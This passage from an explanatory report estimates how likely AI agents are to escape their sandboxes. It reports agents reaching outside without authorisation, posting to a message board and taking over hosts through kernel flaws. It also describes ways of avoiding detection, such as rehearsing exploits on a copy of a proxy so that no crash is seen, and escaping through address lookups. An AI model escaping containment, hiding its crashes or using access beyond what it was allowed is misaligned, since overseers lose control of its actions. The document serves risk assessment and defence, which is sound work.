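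Marchand and colleagues found some evidence that crashes hold agents back. When they let newer models run for much longer, the models sometimes broke their own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could then do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and in 47 to 65 percent of the failed runs of three other models. The crashes tended to come early. The researchers count them as failures because, in a real deployment, a sandbox crash "attracts detection" and leaves the agent unable to act.

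But Mythos Preview escaped in the other 76 runs, more than five for every run that ended in a broken sandbox. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about three to one. Accidental crashes would lead to escape much less often, because in these runs every task had a known solution and the models knew that escape was the goal. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where the model first had to find a bug, even the best model gained control in only about one of every 40 crashes. Crashes therefore give plenty of warning when bugs are hard to exploit, and much less when the agent is skilled and the flaw is easy to exploit.

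The argument also assumes that somebody can see the crash. An agent that practises on a copy of a proxy inside its own sandbox can crash the copy many times without alerting anyone. Other ways out involve no crash. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, adds that outside investigators were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites that month. Anthropic, too, found its first three incidents only by searching old transcripts.

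Staff may also see an alarm and not act on it. According to Green, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May but did not act until the package service crashed in early July. The crash was a better alarm than the message board because an outage stops other people's work and somebody has to fix it. But the team rebuilt the service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, and agents later used a known kernel flaw to take over a host. Getting staff to look at a crash is useful only if they also find out what the agent was doing and close the way it got in.

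The reassuring argument is fairly strong for an unaimed failure. An agent that isn't trying to get out is unlikely to hide its crashes or rehearse on a copy, and a host crash would end the accident. The argument is much weaker for a task-driven failure, where the agent has a reason to keep going and can learn from each crash.

### Whether rising conversion rates mean frequent escapes

The argument for alarm is that models have improved quickly. When the conversion rate *p* is small, doubling it halves the number of triggered bugs needed for even odds. In the Firefox test, the share of successful trials rose from about 1 percent to 98 percent in well under a year. If success rates on kernel bugs rose as quickly, an agent that hit even one exploitable bug could probably get out.

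Some published risk analyses share this concern. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control over AI. It asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. A level on such a scale ranks how serious an event was, so it can't replace *p* in the formula. Marchand and colleagues make a more specific recommendation, which is to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. (Docker is a widely used container system.)

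Conversion rates alone don't determine how often agents get out, however. Many sandboxes have more than one layer. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. If an agent had a 1.6 percent chance against each layer and the two failed independently, its chance of getting through both would be

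1.6% × 1.6% ≈ 0.026%,

and even odds would take about 2,700 attempts instead of 43.

Multiplying the layers' rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If each of two layers has survived 150 crashes, each has a limit of 2 percent, and the combined limit is 0.04 percent. Each separate limit has a 5 percent chance of being too low, but if every conversion rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true combined rate is above 0.04 percent is less than 1 percent.

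Assuming that layers fail independently can cause a larger error in the other direction. The same unpatched kernel version may run both inside the virtual machine and on its host. A shared service can also let agents bypass several layers at once, as OpenAI's package service did for agents that never had to defeat the virtual machine. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only for a route that crosses every layer.

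Monitoring adds protection that doesn't depend on how hard a bug is to exploit. Anthropic tested its ordinary product safeguards on the first three incidents it disclosed. The filters that come with Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked two.

Conversion rates also apply only to agents that try to exploit a bug. Anthropic built a test called Siren to see how often models reach outside a sandbox without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The test included 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The prompts could stress urgency or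 the need to search, but they never told the agent to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside.

The newest Claude models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable claim to authorisation in 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Misuse fell sharply while the models got better at writing exploits. Anthropic isn't sure why, but thinks that training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

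As a rough illustration, suppose that an agent that triggers a kernel bug during ordinary work tries to exploit it a quarter of the time, and that 1.6 percent of those attempts succeed. The combined rate is 0.4 percent, so it would take about 170 triggered bugs to reach an even chance of at least one successful exploit. Agents would probably try less than a quarter of the time, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, and writing a kernel exploit takes far more persistence than using a gap that is already open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products have, and Anthropic says that the results are not probabilities for real use.

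When the prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68 to 96 percent. The newest models made such attempts in about 2 percent of scenarios or less. Using 2 percent instead of a quarter in the illustration raises the number of triggered bugs needed for even odds to about 2,200, with no change to the kernel defences or the model's skill at writing exploits.

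The alarming argument may also be right that escapes will be frequent but wrong about the cause. An agent in a misconfigured sandbox could get out on its first day even if the conversion rate for memory-safety bugs were zero. In the container test, four newer models escaped in every run of the three easiest tasks, all of which involved configuration errors. According to UK AISI, such errors are common in the real world and can easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test setups. The team that built the test made some too. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login credentials. Most of the recorded containment failures also began with a connection that somebody had left open.
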